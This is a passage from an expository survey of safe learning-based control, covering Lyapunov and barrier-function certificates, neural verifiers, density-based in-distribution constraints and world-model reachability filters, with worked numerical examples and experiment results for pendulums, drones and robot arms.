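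The resulting guarantee is probabilistic. If the check at step t may be wrong with probability ε_t, the chance of a failure over the whole run is at most the sum of these probabilities. Keeping this bound to 1% over 1,000 steps requires each check to be right with probability 99.999%. The designer must also have, before the machine collects any data, a linear backup controller and an invariant set that the machine never leaves under this controller, whatever the disturbances and sensor noise.

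## Learning to balance a pendulum without letting it fall

The ellipse that protects a pendulum from an untrusted controller is derived from the pendulum's equations. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) examines what a Lyapunov function can still guarantee when those equations are partly wrong. Its algorithm improves a policy by trial and error, but experiments only inside a region from which, judging by the data so far, the policy can bring the system back. The region can grow as data accumulate.

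### A Lyapunov condition with error bars

Let the next state be f(s, a) = m(s, a) + e(s, a), where m is an approximate model that the designer already has and e is its unknown error. A Gaussian process, as in Goodall and Belardinelli's later filter, estimates e from measurements. It predicts the next state as μ, with standard deviation σ. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The system is deterministic, and neither the dynamics nor the policy has jumps. A small change in the input changes the output by at most a known multiple, the Lipschitz constant.
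- With probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βσ of μ for all states and actions at once, after any number of measurements.
- The designer has a Lyapunov function V.
- The designer has an initial policy that stabilizes the system in some region, however small.

In their experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the total future cost under the policy as V. That equals the cost of the current step plus the total future cost from the next state, so V falls at every step that has a positive cost.

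V has to fall from every state in the region, but a computer can check only finitely many. The algorithm therefore checks a grid of states and requires at each of them that

V(μ) + Lᵥβσ < V(s) − Lτ.

The left-hand side is the highest value V could have at the next state, given the model's error bars and the steepest slope Lᵥ of V. On the right, τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L limits how fast the one-step change in V can vary between states. That change therefore differs by at most Lτ between any state and its nearest grid point. If V falls by more than Lτ at every grid point, it also falls at every state in between.

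Take a system with one variable x and V = |x|, so Lᵥ = 1. If a change in x changes the next state by at most twice as much, L is 2 + 1 = 3. With grid points 0.01 apart, τ is 0.005 and the margin Lτ is 0.015. Suppose the model predicts that the policy halves x.

- At x = 0.4, the prediction is 0.2 and the limit is 0.385, so the point passes if βσ is below 0.185.
- At x = 0.8, the point passes if βσ is below 0.385. Without data nearby, βσ might be 0.5, and the certified region would then end before 0.8.
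- At x = 0.02, the prediction is 0.01 and the limit is 0.005, so the point fails even if the model is perfect. The designer has to treat the immediate surroundings of the equilibrium separately.

The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It adjusts the policy to lower the predicted cost, with a penalty for violating the condition above.
2. It finds the largest c for which every grid point with V ≤ c passes. The states with V ≤ c form the certified region.
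3. Among the states and actions in this region whose next state is also certain to be in it, the algorithm picks the pair about which the model is least certain.
4. The current policy drives the system to that state, the system carries out the chosen action, and the measurement improves the model.

The chosen action can be one that the policy would never take, as long as the system ends up in the region, from which the policy can recover. If an update makes the region smaller, the designer can go back to the previous policy.

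Berkenkamp and colleagues also proved that an idealized version of their algorithm explores fully. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never leaves the region of safe recovery. After finitely many measurements, it has certified at least as much as an algorithm given the effect of every safe action to within a chosen accuracy. The proof also assumes that e is a smooth function whose complexity stays below a known bound. The designer has to supply this bound, which enters the formula for β. The guarantee of full exploration does not extend to the practical algorithm.

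### Fifty measurements

The experiment used a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large tilts. The approximate model was linear, with too low a mass and no friction. The initial policy therefore pushed too weakly and was safe only near the upright position. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and the policy performed much better. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the new policy could recover from every state in the certified region.

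However, this run did not have the theorem's full guarantee. The theoretical β was so conservative that learning would have needed far more data, so Berkenkamp and colleagues set it to 2. A normally distributed error exceeds two standard deviations about 5% of the time, so the check at each grid point is highly reliable, but the theorem requires all the checks to be right at once. The comparison with the true region is good evidence that nothing went wrong, but it is possible only in simulation.

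The grid also limits the method to systems with few variables, as it does in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller that avoids certifying a whole region in advance. The controller plans a short path at every step, with error bounds around it, and requires the path to end in a set known to be safe. Koller and colleagues tested it on a pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole.

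### Training a network to be a Lyapunov function

Other researchers assume that the equations are known and train a neural network to serve as V, often together with the controller. Chang, Roohi and Gao set the pattern in *Neural Lyapunov Control* in 2019:

1. Training adjusts the network on sampled states, with penalties wherever V is not positive or does not fall.
2. A verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions.
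3. If it finds any, they join the training data and training resumes. If it proves that none exist, V is a valid certificate.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the 2019 method did not make the controller output the exact action that holds the system at the target. The target was therefore not an equilibrium, which the proof requires, so the claimed convergence did not follow.

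Verifiers can cover infinitely many states because they compute bounds over whole boxes of states. Consider a variable x that changes at the rate −x + x³, with V = x². V then changes at the rate −2x² + 2x⁴, which has to be negative. For x between 0.5 and 0.9, the first term is at most −0.5 and the second at most 1.31. Their sum is at most 0.81, which settles nothing. Splitting the interval tightens the bounds:

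| Interval | Upper bound on the rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.02 | V falls |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | −0.16 | V falls |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.03 | Split again |
| 0.8 to 0.85 | −0.24 | V falls |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | −0.13 | V falls |

V therefore decreases throughout the original interval. An interval that starts at zero never passes the check, however short it is, so verifiers usually exclude a tiny neighbourhood of the equilibrium from it.

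*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used program that works this way but uses tighter bounds than the ones above. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. Random tests cannot replace such a proof, because if violations fill one ten-thousandth of a region, 10,000 random samples have a 37% chance of missing them all.

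### Proofs, searches and samples

In their 2025 experiments, Li and colleagues used three kinds of check. The strongest was a proof over the whole region, apart from a small set around the equilibrium. The next was a gradient-based search for violations, which cannot prove that there are none. The weakest was simulating many runs from random starting states to see whether they all converged.

| System | State variables | Strongest successful check | Time for the proof |
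|---|---|---|---|
| Six settings of simple systems, including a pendulum | 2 | Proof | 3–4 seconds each |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Proof | 21 hours |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Search, plus a proof that a smaller set is invariant | 58 hours |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | Simulated runs | None |

The proof for the six-variable drone shows that the drone stays in the smaller set, but not that it converges. Invariance is easier to prove because V only has to fall in a thin shell at the edge of the set.

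For the 12-variable drone, more than a million simulated runs all converged, but a longer search often still found states where V did not decrease. When Li and colleagues left out the counterexample stage for the cart and the planar drone, every controller passed the simulation test but failed the search. V therefore did not prove that the controllers were stable, although they may well have been.

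On the cart, the certified region was over 330 times as large as the best earlier one. On the planar drone, it was more than 150,000 times as large, but the evidence for that region comes from a search rather than a proof.

Proofs for the planar drone are easier in discrete time because the verifier compares V at two states and doesn't have to bound products of derivatives. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) gave the first formal neural certificate for a planar drone that receives six lidar distances instead of its full state. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, 2024) then made verification for this task more than 11 times faster than the previous best and enlarged the region 164-fold. Its method trains on the verifier's bounds over whole boxes of states, not only on individual counterexamples, so the trained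 network is easier to verify.

Looking several steps ahead can also enlarge the certified region. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions (2025)* lets V rise at some steps if a weighted combination of its values over several steps falls. For the planar drone, using three steps instead of one increased the region's volume from 103.3 to 113.5, but the proof took longer.

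*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks (2026)* reports that, for the planar drone, checking that V could decrease took one to two hours on an ordinary processor but only five to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

The number of variables doesn't reliably predict how hard a system is to certify. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) certified an epidemic model with ten variables in 77 seconds, but needed 53 minutes for a two-joint robot arm with four variables and a neural network controller. Their V is made of flat pieces, each with a constant slope, so only the system's own equations remain complicated. The epidemic model needed 107 pieces and the arm needed 3,010, and the arm's equations are harder to bound.

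Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that verifying such a V is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. Their program checks an already trained controller over a region the user chooses. For the arm, this region allowed joint angles of up to 22.5° either way. As with the pendulum's ellipse, the safe starting states are those in a sublevel set that fits inside the region.

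Researchers can also handle larger systems by accepting a weaker guarantee or by exploiting repeated structure. For systems with random noise, *Training with Hard Constraints (2026)* proved its conditions over the whole region for up to five variables. A version that relied on samples reached ten variables, but it guarantees only, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the conditions hold outside a small set whose location is unknown. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, reuse controllers and certificates among groups of robots or vehicles that have the same structure.

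### Certificates that depend on their own data

A proof about V applies only to the equations used in it. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control (2021)* first trained a network to approximate the planar drone's dynamics, then verified the Lyapunov conditions for that network. The researchers knew the original equations, so they could also simulate 10,000 runs with them. If a machine's designers have only data, both the learned dynamics and the certificate can be wrong wherever data are missing, and a verifier that uses the same learned dynamics cannot detect the error.

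A safety estimate can also be misleading if the same data were used to choose the set. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate from recorded transitions whether a controller can keep a system in a given set with high probability. Their confidence level applies to a set chosen in advance. It does not automatically apply to one found by searching the same data, because the search favors sets that look safe by chance. If each of 100 unsafe sets had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 99.4%. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore treat a set found this way as a candidate that needs separate certification. The 2017 theorem avoids the problem by requiring error bars that hold everywhere at once, but the pendulum experiment relaxed that requirement.

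Changing the policy can also invalidate the error bars. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that add a safety margin for model error. A designer can set the margin by recording the largest model error in each of many runs and applying conformal prediction, the method behind the robot failure detectors described earlier. The model error in another run of the same policy then stays within the margin with a chosen probability, such as 90%. But adding the margin changes the controller, so it no longer behaves like the policy that produced the data.

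In one example, a machine has to stay at positions x ≥ 0. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the machine moves in the opposite direction to the prediction. The model error is therefore (2 + x) times the size of u. The calibration runs start between 0 and 1 and always use the same negative action, which moves the machine away from zero, so every run is safe. With u = −0.1 and runs of one second, the error stays within 0.31 in 90% of them.

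A barrier-function filter with this margin could require u ≥ 0.31 − 0.3x. In the model, a positive u moves the machine away from the edge, but in reality it moves the machine towards the edge. If the machine starts at x = 0.2 and the policy outputs u = 0, the filter pushes the machine out of the safe set in about 0.65 seconds. At the edge, the model error is 0.62, twice the margin.

To prevent this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the policy in rounds and limit how much each update can increase the model error. They derive the limit from how much a change in the margin can alter the machine's path. The new margin must cover the error measured under the old policy plus the largest increase the update could cause, and this increase depends on the new margin.

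Suppose a margin of 0.2 gave a measured error of 0.3, and that raising the margin increases the error by at most half as much. The new margin r must satisfy r = 0.3 + 0.5(r − 0.2), which gives 0.4. In the example with the reversed direction, the error at the edge is always twice the margin, so no margin is large enough.

With this limit, the guarantee carries over from each policy to the next. It applies to runs of a fixed length whose starting states come from the same distribution as those in the calibration runs. It covers distribution shift caused by the policy, but not shift caused by a change in the machine or its surroundings.

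### Choosing among controllers that are already stable

*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) limits the policy's choices so that learning never needs a new certificate. The researchers prepare a list of stabilizing controllers for a drone, which differ in how strongly they react to errors in quantities such as position and speed. At each step, the learned policy picks a controller from the list instead of setting the thrust directly. If every controller on the list keeps the drone in the same safe set, any sequence of choices does too, including random choices early in training, so no filter is necessary.

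They tested this on a simulated drone that had to hover despite disturbances. The system had 14 state variables. Learning improved the drone's performance, and every policy they evaluated stayed safe. A penalty in the reward for switching controllers reduced unnecessary switches.

The argument depends on one safe set that works for every controller on the list. Controllers that are each stable do not always share one. Suppose one controller turns the state (x, y) into (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y) and another turns it into (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y). Either controller alone brings the state to zero. But if they alternate, starting with the second, the state (1, 0) becomes (4.25, 1) after two steps and about (19.1, 4.5) after four.

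The theorem of Tsai and colleagues gives each controller its own Lyapunov function, which does not by itself rule out such growth. A single Lyapunov function that falls under every controller on the list would, but requiring one might exclude some of the more aggressive controllers. The controllers also use the drone's equations to cancel its nonlinear behavior, so their stability depends on those equations being accurate.

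## Treating the training distribution as the safe set

A certificate can show that a drone stays upright or that a car stops before a wall, but the policy may still reach states unlike any in its training data. A designer can guard against this by defining the failure set as every state-action pair whose density under the training distribution is below a chosen level c. The controller then needs a control-invariant set that avoids these pairs, and Kang and colleagues developed Lyapunov density models to find one.

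### The lowest density on the path ahead

Limiting the density of each action separately is not enough. Suppose a system starts in state A and can take either action 1, which leads to B, or action 2, which leads to C. B and C each have a single action, which leaves the state unchanged.

| State and action | Density P | −log P | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, action 1 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 4.61 |
| A, action 2 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.61 |
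| B, stay | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| C, stay | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

With c = 0.1, a density check allows both actions at A, but action 1 leaves the system stuck at B, where the density is only 0.01.

A Lyapunov density model is a continuous function G(s, a) that meets two conditions:

1. For every state s and action a, there is a next action a' such that G(f(s, a), a') ≤ G(s, a).
2. For every state s and action a, G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a).

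The first condition is the control Lyapunov function condition, applied to state-action pairs. The second requires G to be high for pairs that are rare in the data, because their −log P is high.

Kang and colleagues proved that, for any c, the pairs with G(s, a) ≤ −log c form a control-invariant set in which every pair has a density of at least c. The first condition makes the set invariant, by the same argument as for the sublevel sets of a control Lyapunov function. The second condition gives −log P ≤ G, and G ≤ −log c for every pair in the set, so P ≥ c.

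A large enough constant meets both conditions but is useless, because its sublevel sets contain either every pair or none. The least restrictive G is the one whose sublevel sets are as large as possible. It equals −log of the lowest density the system will encounter if it takes the best possible actions from then on. A program can compute it by setting G to −log P everywhere and repeatedly applying the update

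G(s, a) = max{−log P(s, a), min over a' of G(s', a')},

where s' = f(s, a). This is the Hamilton–Jacobi recursion with the signs reversed and log P in place of the distance from the failure set. In the example, the first round raises G for action 1 from 0.71 to 4.61 and for action 2 from 1.20 to 1.61. The second round changes nothing. The limit for c = 0.1 is −log 0.1 = 2.30, so only action 2 passes.

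A density check that looked two steps ahead would also have rejected action 1, but Kang and colleagues show that for any planning horizon there is a dataset on which such a check fails. For a horizon of ten steps, consider a system that starts at 0 on a line and earns reward for going right. In half of the recorded runs it goes left to −10 and stays there for one step. In the other half it goes right to 10 and then takes one of 1,000 actions at random. Every state-action pair on the way to 10 has a density of 1/22, but each action at 10 has a density of only 1/22,000. A planner that checks ten steps ahead finds only the higher density and goes right, whereas G rejects the first move right, after which the data contain no example of turning back.

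### Learning G from recorded transitions

The update requires P and the next state, s'. Kang and colleagues estimate P with a neural network and take s' from the recorded transitions, so training G requires neither the machine's equations nor new trials. They train a second network to approximate G by moving its output towards the right-hand side of the update. They train a third network, the policy, to output the action with the lowest G, because searching over all continuous actions at each step would take too long.

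Taking the minimum over actions tends to select actions whose G is underestimated, just as taking the maximum in offline reinforcement learning tends to select actions whose value is overestimated. Kang and colleagues therefore add the conservative Q-learning penalty with its sign reversed, which raises G for actions absent from the data.

Once trained, G constrains a planner that uses a learned dynamics model. At each step, the planner looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward among those with G(s, a) ≤ −log c, carries out the first and plans again. If no sampled action satisfies this constraint, the policy trained with G takes over. The constraint is meant to prevent model exploitation by keeping the planner where the dynamics model had training data. Because G does not depend on the reward, it can be reused for different tasks on the same machine.

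### How errors in G spread

Kang and colleagues also analyze what happens when training does not fit G exactly. Let ε be the largest average error that any round of training adds, weighting each pair by its density. Let γ be a discount factor that multiplies G(s', a') in the update, so that unfamiliar states further ahead count for less. After many rounds, according to their bound, the average error in G is at most

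Rε/(1 − γ),

where R, the recoverability, is the largest factor by which density can rise along any path. A large R means that the system can get from rare pairs back to common ones.

Their proof, however, needs R to be the largest factor by which density can fall, because an error at a rare pair passes back to the common pairs that lead to it. In the example with A, B and C, density never rises along a path, so R is 1 by their definition, but density falls 49-fold after action 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and every round leaves G at B too high by 0.1, with no other errors. Then ε is 0.001 and the bound with R = 1 is 0.01. But most of the error at B passes back to action 1, and the true average error is about 0.045. With R = 49 the bound is 0.49, which is correct but loose. Densities in real data can vary by many orders of magnitude, so the corrected bound may be too loose to be useful in practice.

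Discounting also weakens the guarantee over time. If P assigns probabilities to a discrete set of pairs, then even with perfect training, the density t steps ahead is guaranteed only to be at least c raised to the power 1/γᵗ. For c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this lower bound is 0.078 after 10 steps and 0.0019 after 100. Setting γ = 1 removes the decay but makes the error bound infinite. Kang and colleagues give a finite bound for γ = 1 only if the system settles, within a fixed number of steps, into states where G and −log P nearly agree.

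### A hopper, a lander and a glucose controller

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks.

| Task | State variables | Recorded transitions | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 12 | 8.5 million | Reach one of five positions |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 1.65 million | Land on one of two pads |
| Insulin dosing | 2 | 1 million | Keep blood glucose near 140 |

The experiments compared four planners, which used no constraint, a limit on density, a limit on the disagreement among five dynamics models, or a limit on G. Each ran with five random seeds. The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded. Limiting density or disagreement helped, and the planner with the limit on G performed best on all three tasks.

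The choice of the threshold c, which Kang and colleagues expressed as a percentile of the values in the dataset, mattered a great deal. At the 0th percentile the hopper fell over, at the 50th it hopped to its target, and at the 100th it stood still, staying in familiar states but not reaching its target. The main comparison used the best threshold for each method, which a designer would not know before testing the machine, so Kang and colleagues also compared total performance over a range of thresholds.

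All the planners looked only one step ahead. A density limit is weakest at that horizon because it cannot detect a trap even two steps away, so a longer horizon might have narrowed the gap.

There is no direct way to measure whether a run stayed in-distribution. Kang and colleagues used the failure rate as a proxy because their data consist mostly of states where the hopper is upright or the patient's glucose is at a safe level. But for the hopper and the lander, they manually assigned a low density to the points where recorded runs ended early. G therefore contained some direct information about failure, so a low failure rate in those two tasks is not purely a result of staying near the data.

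### Barrier functions from safe demonstrations

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, applied the idea to controllers that work from camera images. They use a control barrier function that should be positive in states like those in the data and negative elsewhere. One network compresses each image into a few numbers, the latent state, and another predicts how the latent state changes with the action. The filter solves the same kind of quadratic program as an ordinary barrier-function filter, in under 5 milliseconds.

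Training B requires examples of unfamiliar states, which the data by definition lack. Castañeda and colleagues generate them in three steps:

1. They train a behavior-cloning model that gives the probability density of each action in a state.
2. In each recorded state they sample random actions and keep those with a low density.
3. They use the learned dynamics to predict where these actions lead one step later, and label those states unsafe.

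The training loss penalizes B when it is too low in recorded states or too high in generated ones. A third penalty applies when a recorded action would make B fall faster than the barrier condition allows, so B should permit the actions the demonstrators took.

In the first of two simulated tests, a round robot had to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle, and its controller headed straight for the goal. In the second, a car's controller drove straight at 3.5 m/s through a corridor with four right-angled turns. The table gives the share of time spent in collision or, for the robot, outside the room. The intervention score is the sum of the squared changes the filter made to the actions.

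| Filter | Robot: collision | Robot: intervention | Car: collision | Car: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72% | 0 | 81.00% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.28% | 109 | 1.56% | 278 |
| Limit on action density, strictest setting | 2.48% | 189 | 8.78% | 751 |
| Disagreement among models, best setting | 42.88% | 53 | 78.60% | 43 |

The density filter did worse even though it received the true state instead of images. However, both alternatives were at a disadvantage because they let the original action through whenever none of 200 sampled actions passed. The test also used controllers that ignored obstacles, so it demonstrates collision avoidance rather than recovering a learned policy that has drifted away from its training data.

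Castañeda and colleagues point out that their filter has no guarantee. Training encourages the barrier conditions at individual data points, which does not ensure that any set is invariant. Kang and colleagues' theorem provides a guarantee only if G meets both conditions everywhere, and training a neural network on samples does not ensure that it will.

A filter also changes which states the machine visits, so it can move the machine away from the filter's own training data. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, add a training penalty to discourage this. They sample random actions in safe recorded states, predict the next states, and lower the barrier function B at those predicted states, much as conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. In four simulated environments, their filter kept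 the system safe and near the training data more reliably than earlier methods, with little effect on the task. But the predictions come from a learned dynamics model, which can be wrong for the same unfamiliar actions.

### Keeping a robot arm where its policy works

In *Latent Policy Barrier*, Sun and Song (2025) use the demonstrations as the boundary. They measure how unfamiliar an image is by its distance from the nearest demonstration image in the policy's latent space. If the distance exceeds a threshold, a dynamics model predicts the outcome of the planned actions, and the method adjusts those actions to bring the predicted image closer to the demonstrations.

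The policy learns only from expert demonstrations, but the dynamics model also learns from runs of half-trained versions of the policy. Those runs give the dynamics model data on the mistakes it must correct, without teaching the policy to imitate them. With a fifth of the usual demonstrations, the method raised success from 68% to 85% on a simulated transport task and from 27% to 39% on hanging up a tool. Retraining the policy on its own successful runs instead gave 79% and 29%. On a third task, Square, both methods raised success from 56% to 65%.

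The method steers towards one predicted image a short time ahead. It does not check whether the arm can stay among familiar images afterwards, so it does not give a control-invariant set, and the arm could still enter a trap like state B.

Two papers from the University of New Hampshire do try to construct an invariant set for an arm with a camera on its hand. In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) include a hand pose in the set if the target would be visible from it and the policy's image encoder would produce features similar to those of the demonstration images. They build a 3D model of the scene from photographs to generate views from poses missing from the demonstrations. Near the edge of the set, a controller changes the policy's action to keep the hand inside.

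The argument for invariance uses Nagumo's 1942 condition that, from every point on the set's edge, the system must be able to move inwards or along the edge. Ahmed and colleagues satisfy it by assuming that the hand can move in any direction at any time. This assumption is reasonable for a slow arm in free space but not for a fast machine with momentum, such as the pendulum in earlier sections.

They call the result an execution guarantee, meaning that the policy achieves its highest attainable success rate from inside the set. On a real robot arm that sorted candy, two policies succeeded in 50–70% of runs without the controller and 82–87% with it. The improvement in simulation is harder to judge because one policy's success rate without the controller was 40% over 60 runs and 70% over 100 runs in the same conditions, a larger difference than chance would normally produce.

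Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, added a third criterion, whether the hand is well placed to grasp the object. A small network combines the three scores into a margin h(s, a), which is positive as long as the task can still succeed. A second network learns

Q(s, a) = min{h(s, a), γQ(s', π(s'))},

the lowest discounted margin over the rest of the run. It resembles G with the signs reversed, but it follows the policy's own next action π(s') instead of the best available one. Q is therefore negative where the policy would fail, even if another controller could still succeed. When Q is negative, the method changes the action in small steps in the direction that raises Q most, until Q is no longer negative.

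Learning where the policy fails requires examples of failure, which Ahmed and Begum collected in a visual copy of the workspace built from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They moved and rotated the objects and added noise to the actions, producing about 500 runs per task, of which roughly 40% failed.

On two tasks with a real arm, picking up a candy and placing it in a bowl, success rose from 20–25% to 100% over 50 runs each. Fifty successes in 50 runs put the true rate above 94% with 95% confidence. The 25% baseline may come from a different number of runs, since 25% of 50 is 12.5.

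The results apply to objects within 5 cm and 30° of their positions in the demonstrations. Ahmed and Begum describe their safe set as empirical and do not claim it is truly invariant. In 8% of real grasp failures, the visual copy had predicted success, because it does not simulate contact and friction.

### Familiar states where the policy is wrong

Density measures how often a situation occurred in the data, but the number of examples a policy needs depends on the task. The same level c applies to driving along an empty road, where a few examples may be enough, and to inserting a key into a lock, where hundreds may not be.

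Ahmed and Begum found that their policies often failed even within the training distribution. Five versions of the policy, trained from different random starting points, tended to choose the same wrong action. Disagreement among them identified failures barely better than chance, scoring 0.525 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Q, which had learned from labeled failures, scored 0.999 on the same data. A density model does not use such labels.

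Density also depends on the variables used to describe the state. Suppose a car's recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 20 m/s, so the density is the same at 5 m/s and 20 m/s. If the designer records the stopping distance, v²/10, instead of the speed v, the density at 20 m/s becomes a quarter of the density at 5 m/s, because the faster speeds are spread over a longer range of distances. A density threshold could then exclude 20 m/s, although the data are the same. A neural network that compresses images into a latent state also determines the variables, and nobody has checked whether distances or densities in that latent space reflect what matters for control.

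### Familiar states that are dangerous

A robot that has fallen over usually lies still. If recording continues after the fall, the data contain the same state and action repeatedly, so that state and action have high density. The robot can also stay in that state forever. A Lyapunov density model would therefore count lying on the ground as safely in-distribution.

Kang and colleagues avoided this in two of their tasks by giving early endings low-density labels. Castañeda and colleagues assume that the demonstrations contain no failures and no states from which failure is already unavoidable. The second assumption is harder to check. In their driving test, a person collected the data by hand to make sure that no recording ended with the vehicle heading into a wall.

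Tabbara and Sibai instead use recordings of safe and unsafe behavior, with a label for each state. They train a barrier function to be negative in the unsafe states and, through the added penalty, low in unfamiliar ones. This separates physical danger from unfamiliarity, but someone has to supply the labels.

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) links density to safety through a limit on cost. It replaces the density of the data with an estimate of how often a policy visits each state-action pair. If a policy's expected total cost is at most d and the highest cost per step is C, the policy can visit a pair with cost C at most d/C times on average, with later visits discounted. Any pair it visits more often must therefore have a cost below C. But this holds only for a policy that already meets the limit, and a frequently visited pair can still have a substantial cost.

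Han and colleagues simulate runs with a learned model, select segments that meet a Lyapunov condition, and give them to the policy as examples to follow, without retraining it. They report as little as half the cost and failure rate of other safe methods, with equal or better reward. The selection relies on the learned model, so it is least reliable where the model lacks data.

### When the data contain no useful set

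The largest invariant set at a given density level may be tiny or empty. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-variable system that spirals away from the origin if left alone. In one dataset, the states are spread evenly and the actions are random, mostly close to zero. Small actions cannot stop the spiral, and the larger ones that could are rare, so at a high density level only a small region around the origin is invariant. In another dataset, a noisy controller holds the system near the origin, so the actions needed to stay there are common and most of the high-density region is invariant.

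The size of the dataset matters less than whether it includes actions that keep the system within the data. Suppose a million recordings show trains travelling from kilometre 0 to kilometre 100 at full speed. The recordings cover the whole route, but no recorded action stops the train before it passes kilometre 100, where the data ends. No density level above zero therefore gives an invariant set.

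Demonstrations that end at rest avoid this if the data also contain the action that holds the machine in its final state. But if the demonstrations follow one narrow path, the invariant set may be equally narrow, and a small push can take the machine out of it. The theorem doesn't provide a way to return to the set from outside. In the hopper and lander tasks, Kang and colleagues, who proved the theorem, added random noise to the experts' actions to widen the data, much as noise injection does for behavior cloning.

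Lowering c enlarges the set but admits pairs supported by less data. In the example with A, B and C, a level of 0.25 allows no actions, because even C has a density of only 0.20. At 0.1, the system can move from A to C and stay there. At 0.005, every action is allowed, including the one that leads to B.

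## Safety filters inside a learned world model

If a robot's training data include accidents, people can label them, and reachability analysis can then find the states from which an accident is unavoidable. But that analysis needs the dynamics f, and nobody has equations for how sweets slide around in an open bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces f with a world model, a learned model that compresses camera images into a latent state and predicts how that state changes with the robot's actions. The resulting filter can prevent spills and toppled objects, but the world model may be wrong outside its training data.

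### Reachability from camera images

The filter has five parts:

1. An encoder turns the current images and the robot's joint readings into a latent state z.
2. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state z' from z and an action.
3. A failure classifier l(z) learns from labeled images to output a positive number for safe states and a negative one for failures. It replaces the distance from the failure set.
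4. A value function V(z) estimates the lowest l that the robot will ever reach if it acts as well as possible. A backup policy learns to choose the actions that keep V highest.
5. A switching rule like that of Simplex checks V at the state where, according to the dynamics network, the task policy's action would lead. If V is not above a small threshold there, the backup policy takes over.

The encoder and the dynamics network learn from recordings of successes, failures and random movements. V and the backup policy then learn from imagined runs, which are simulated inside the world model, so training them causes no further accidents. Each imagined run starts from a recorded observation. In one experiment, the runs lasted only 25 steps so that they would not drift too far from the data.

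In that experiment the latent state contained 544 numbers, far too many for a grid. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to approximate V, with the update

V(z) = (1 − γ)l(z) + γ min{l(z), max over a of V(z')}.

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi recursion with a discount factor γ, which makes repeated updates converge to a single function but also makes distant failures count for less. If l is 1 before a failure and −1 after it, a state n steps from an unavoidable failure has V = 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, V is positive when the failure is 69 or more steps away, so the filter would accept an irrecoverable state. With γ = 0.9999, this happens only when the failure is at least about 6,900 steps away.

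### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

The first test was a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The backup policy that used camera images avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states in which it was possible to do so. A backup policy that received the car's true position and heading avoided one from 246.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28, but V had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share with a fallen red block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

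A real robot arm then had to lift an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a poor policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, where careless lifting spilled nothing. With the bag open, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 runs, and in 3 of those it lost a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

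The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colors and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with classic and peanut M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognized the similarity between the bags, but that the dynamics network had only learned how a Skittles bag moves.

Researchers have since tried the method on larger machines. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) tests such a filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot, with an external graphics processor doing the computation.

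### A safe prediction for an unfamiliar action

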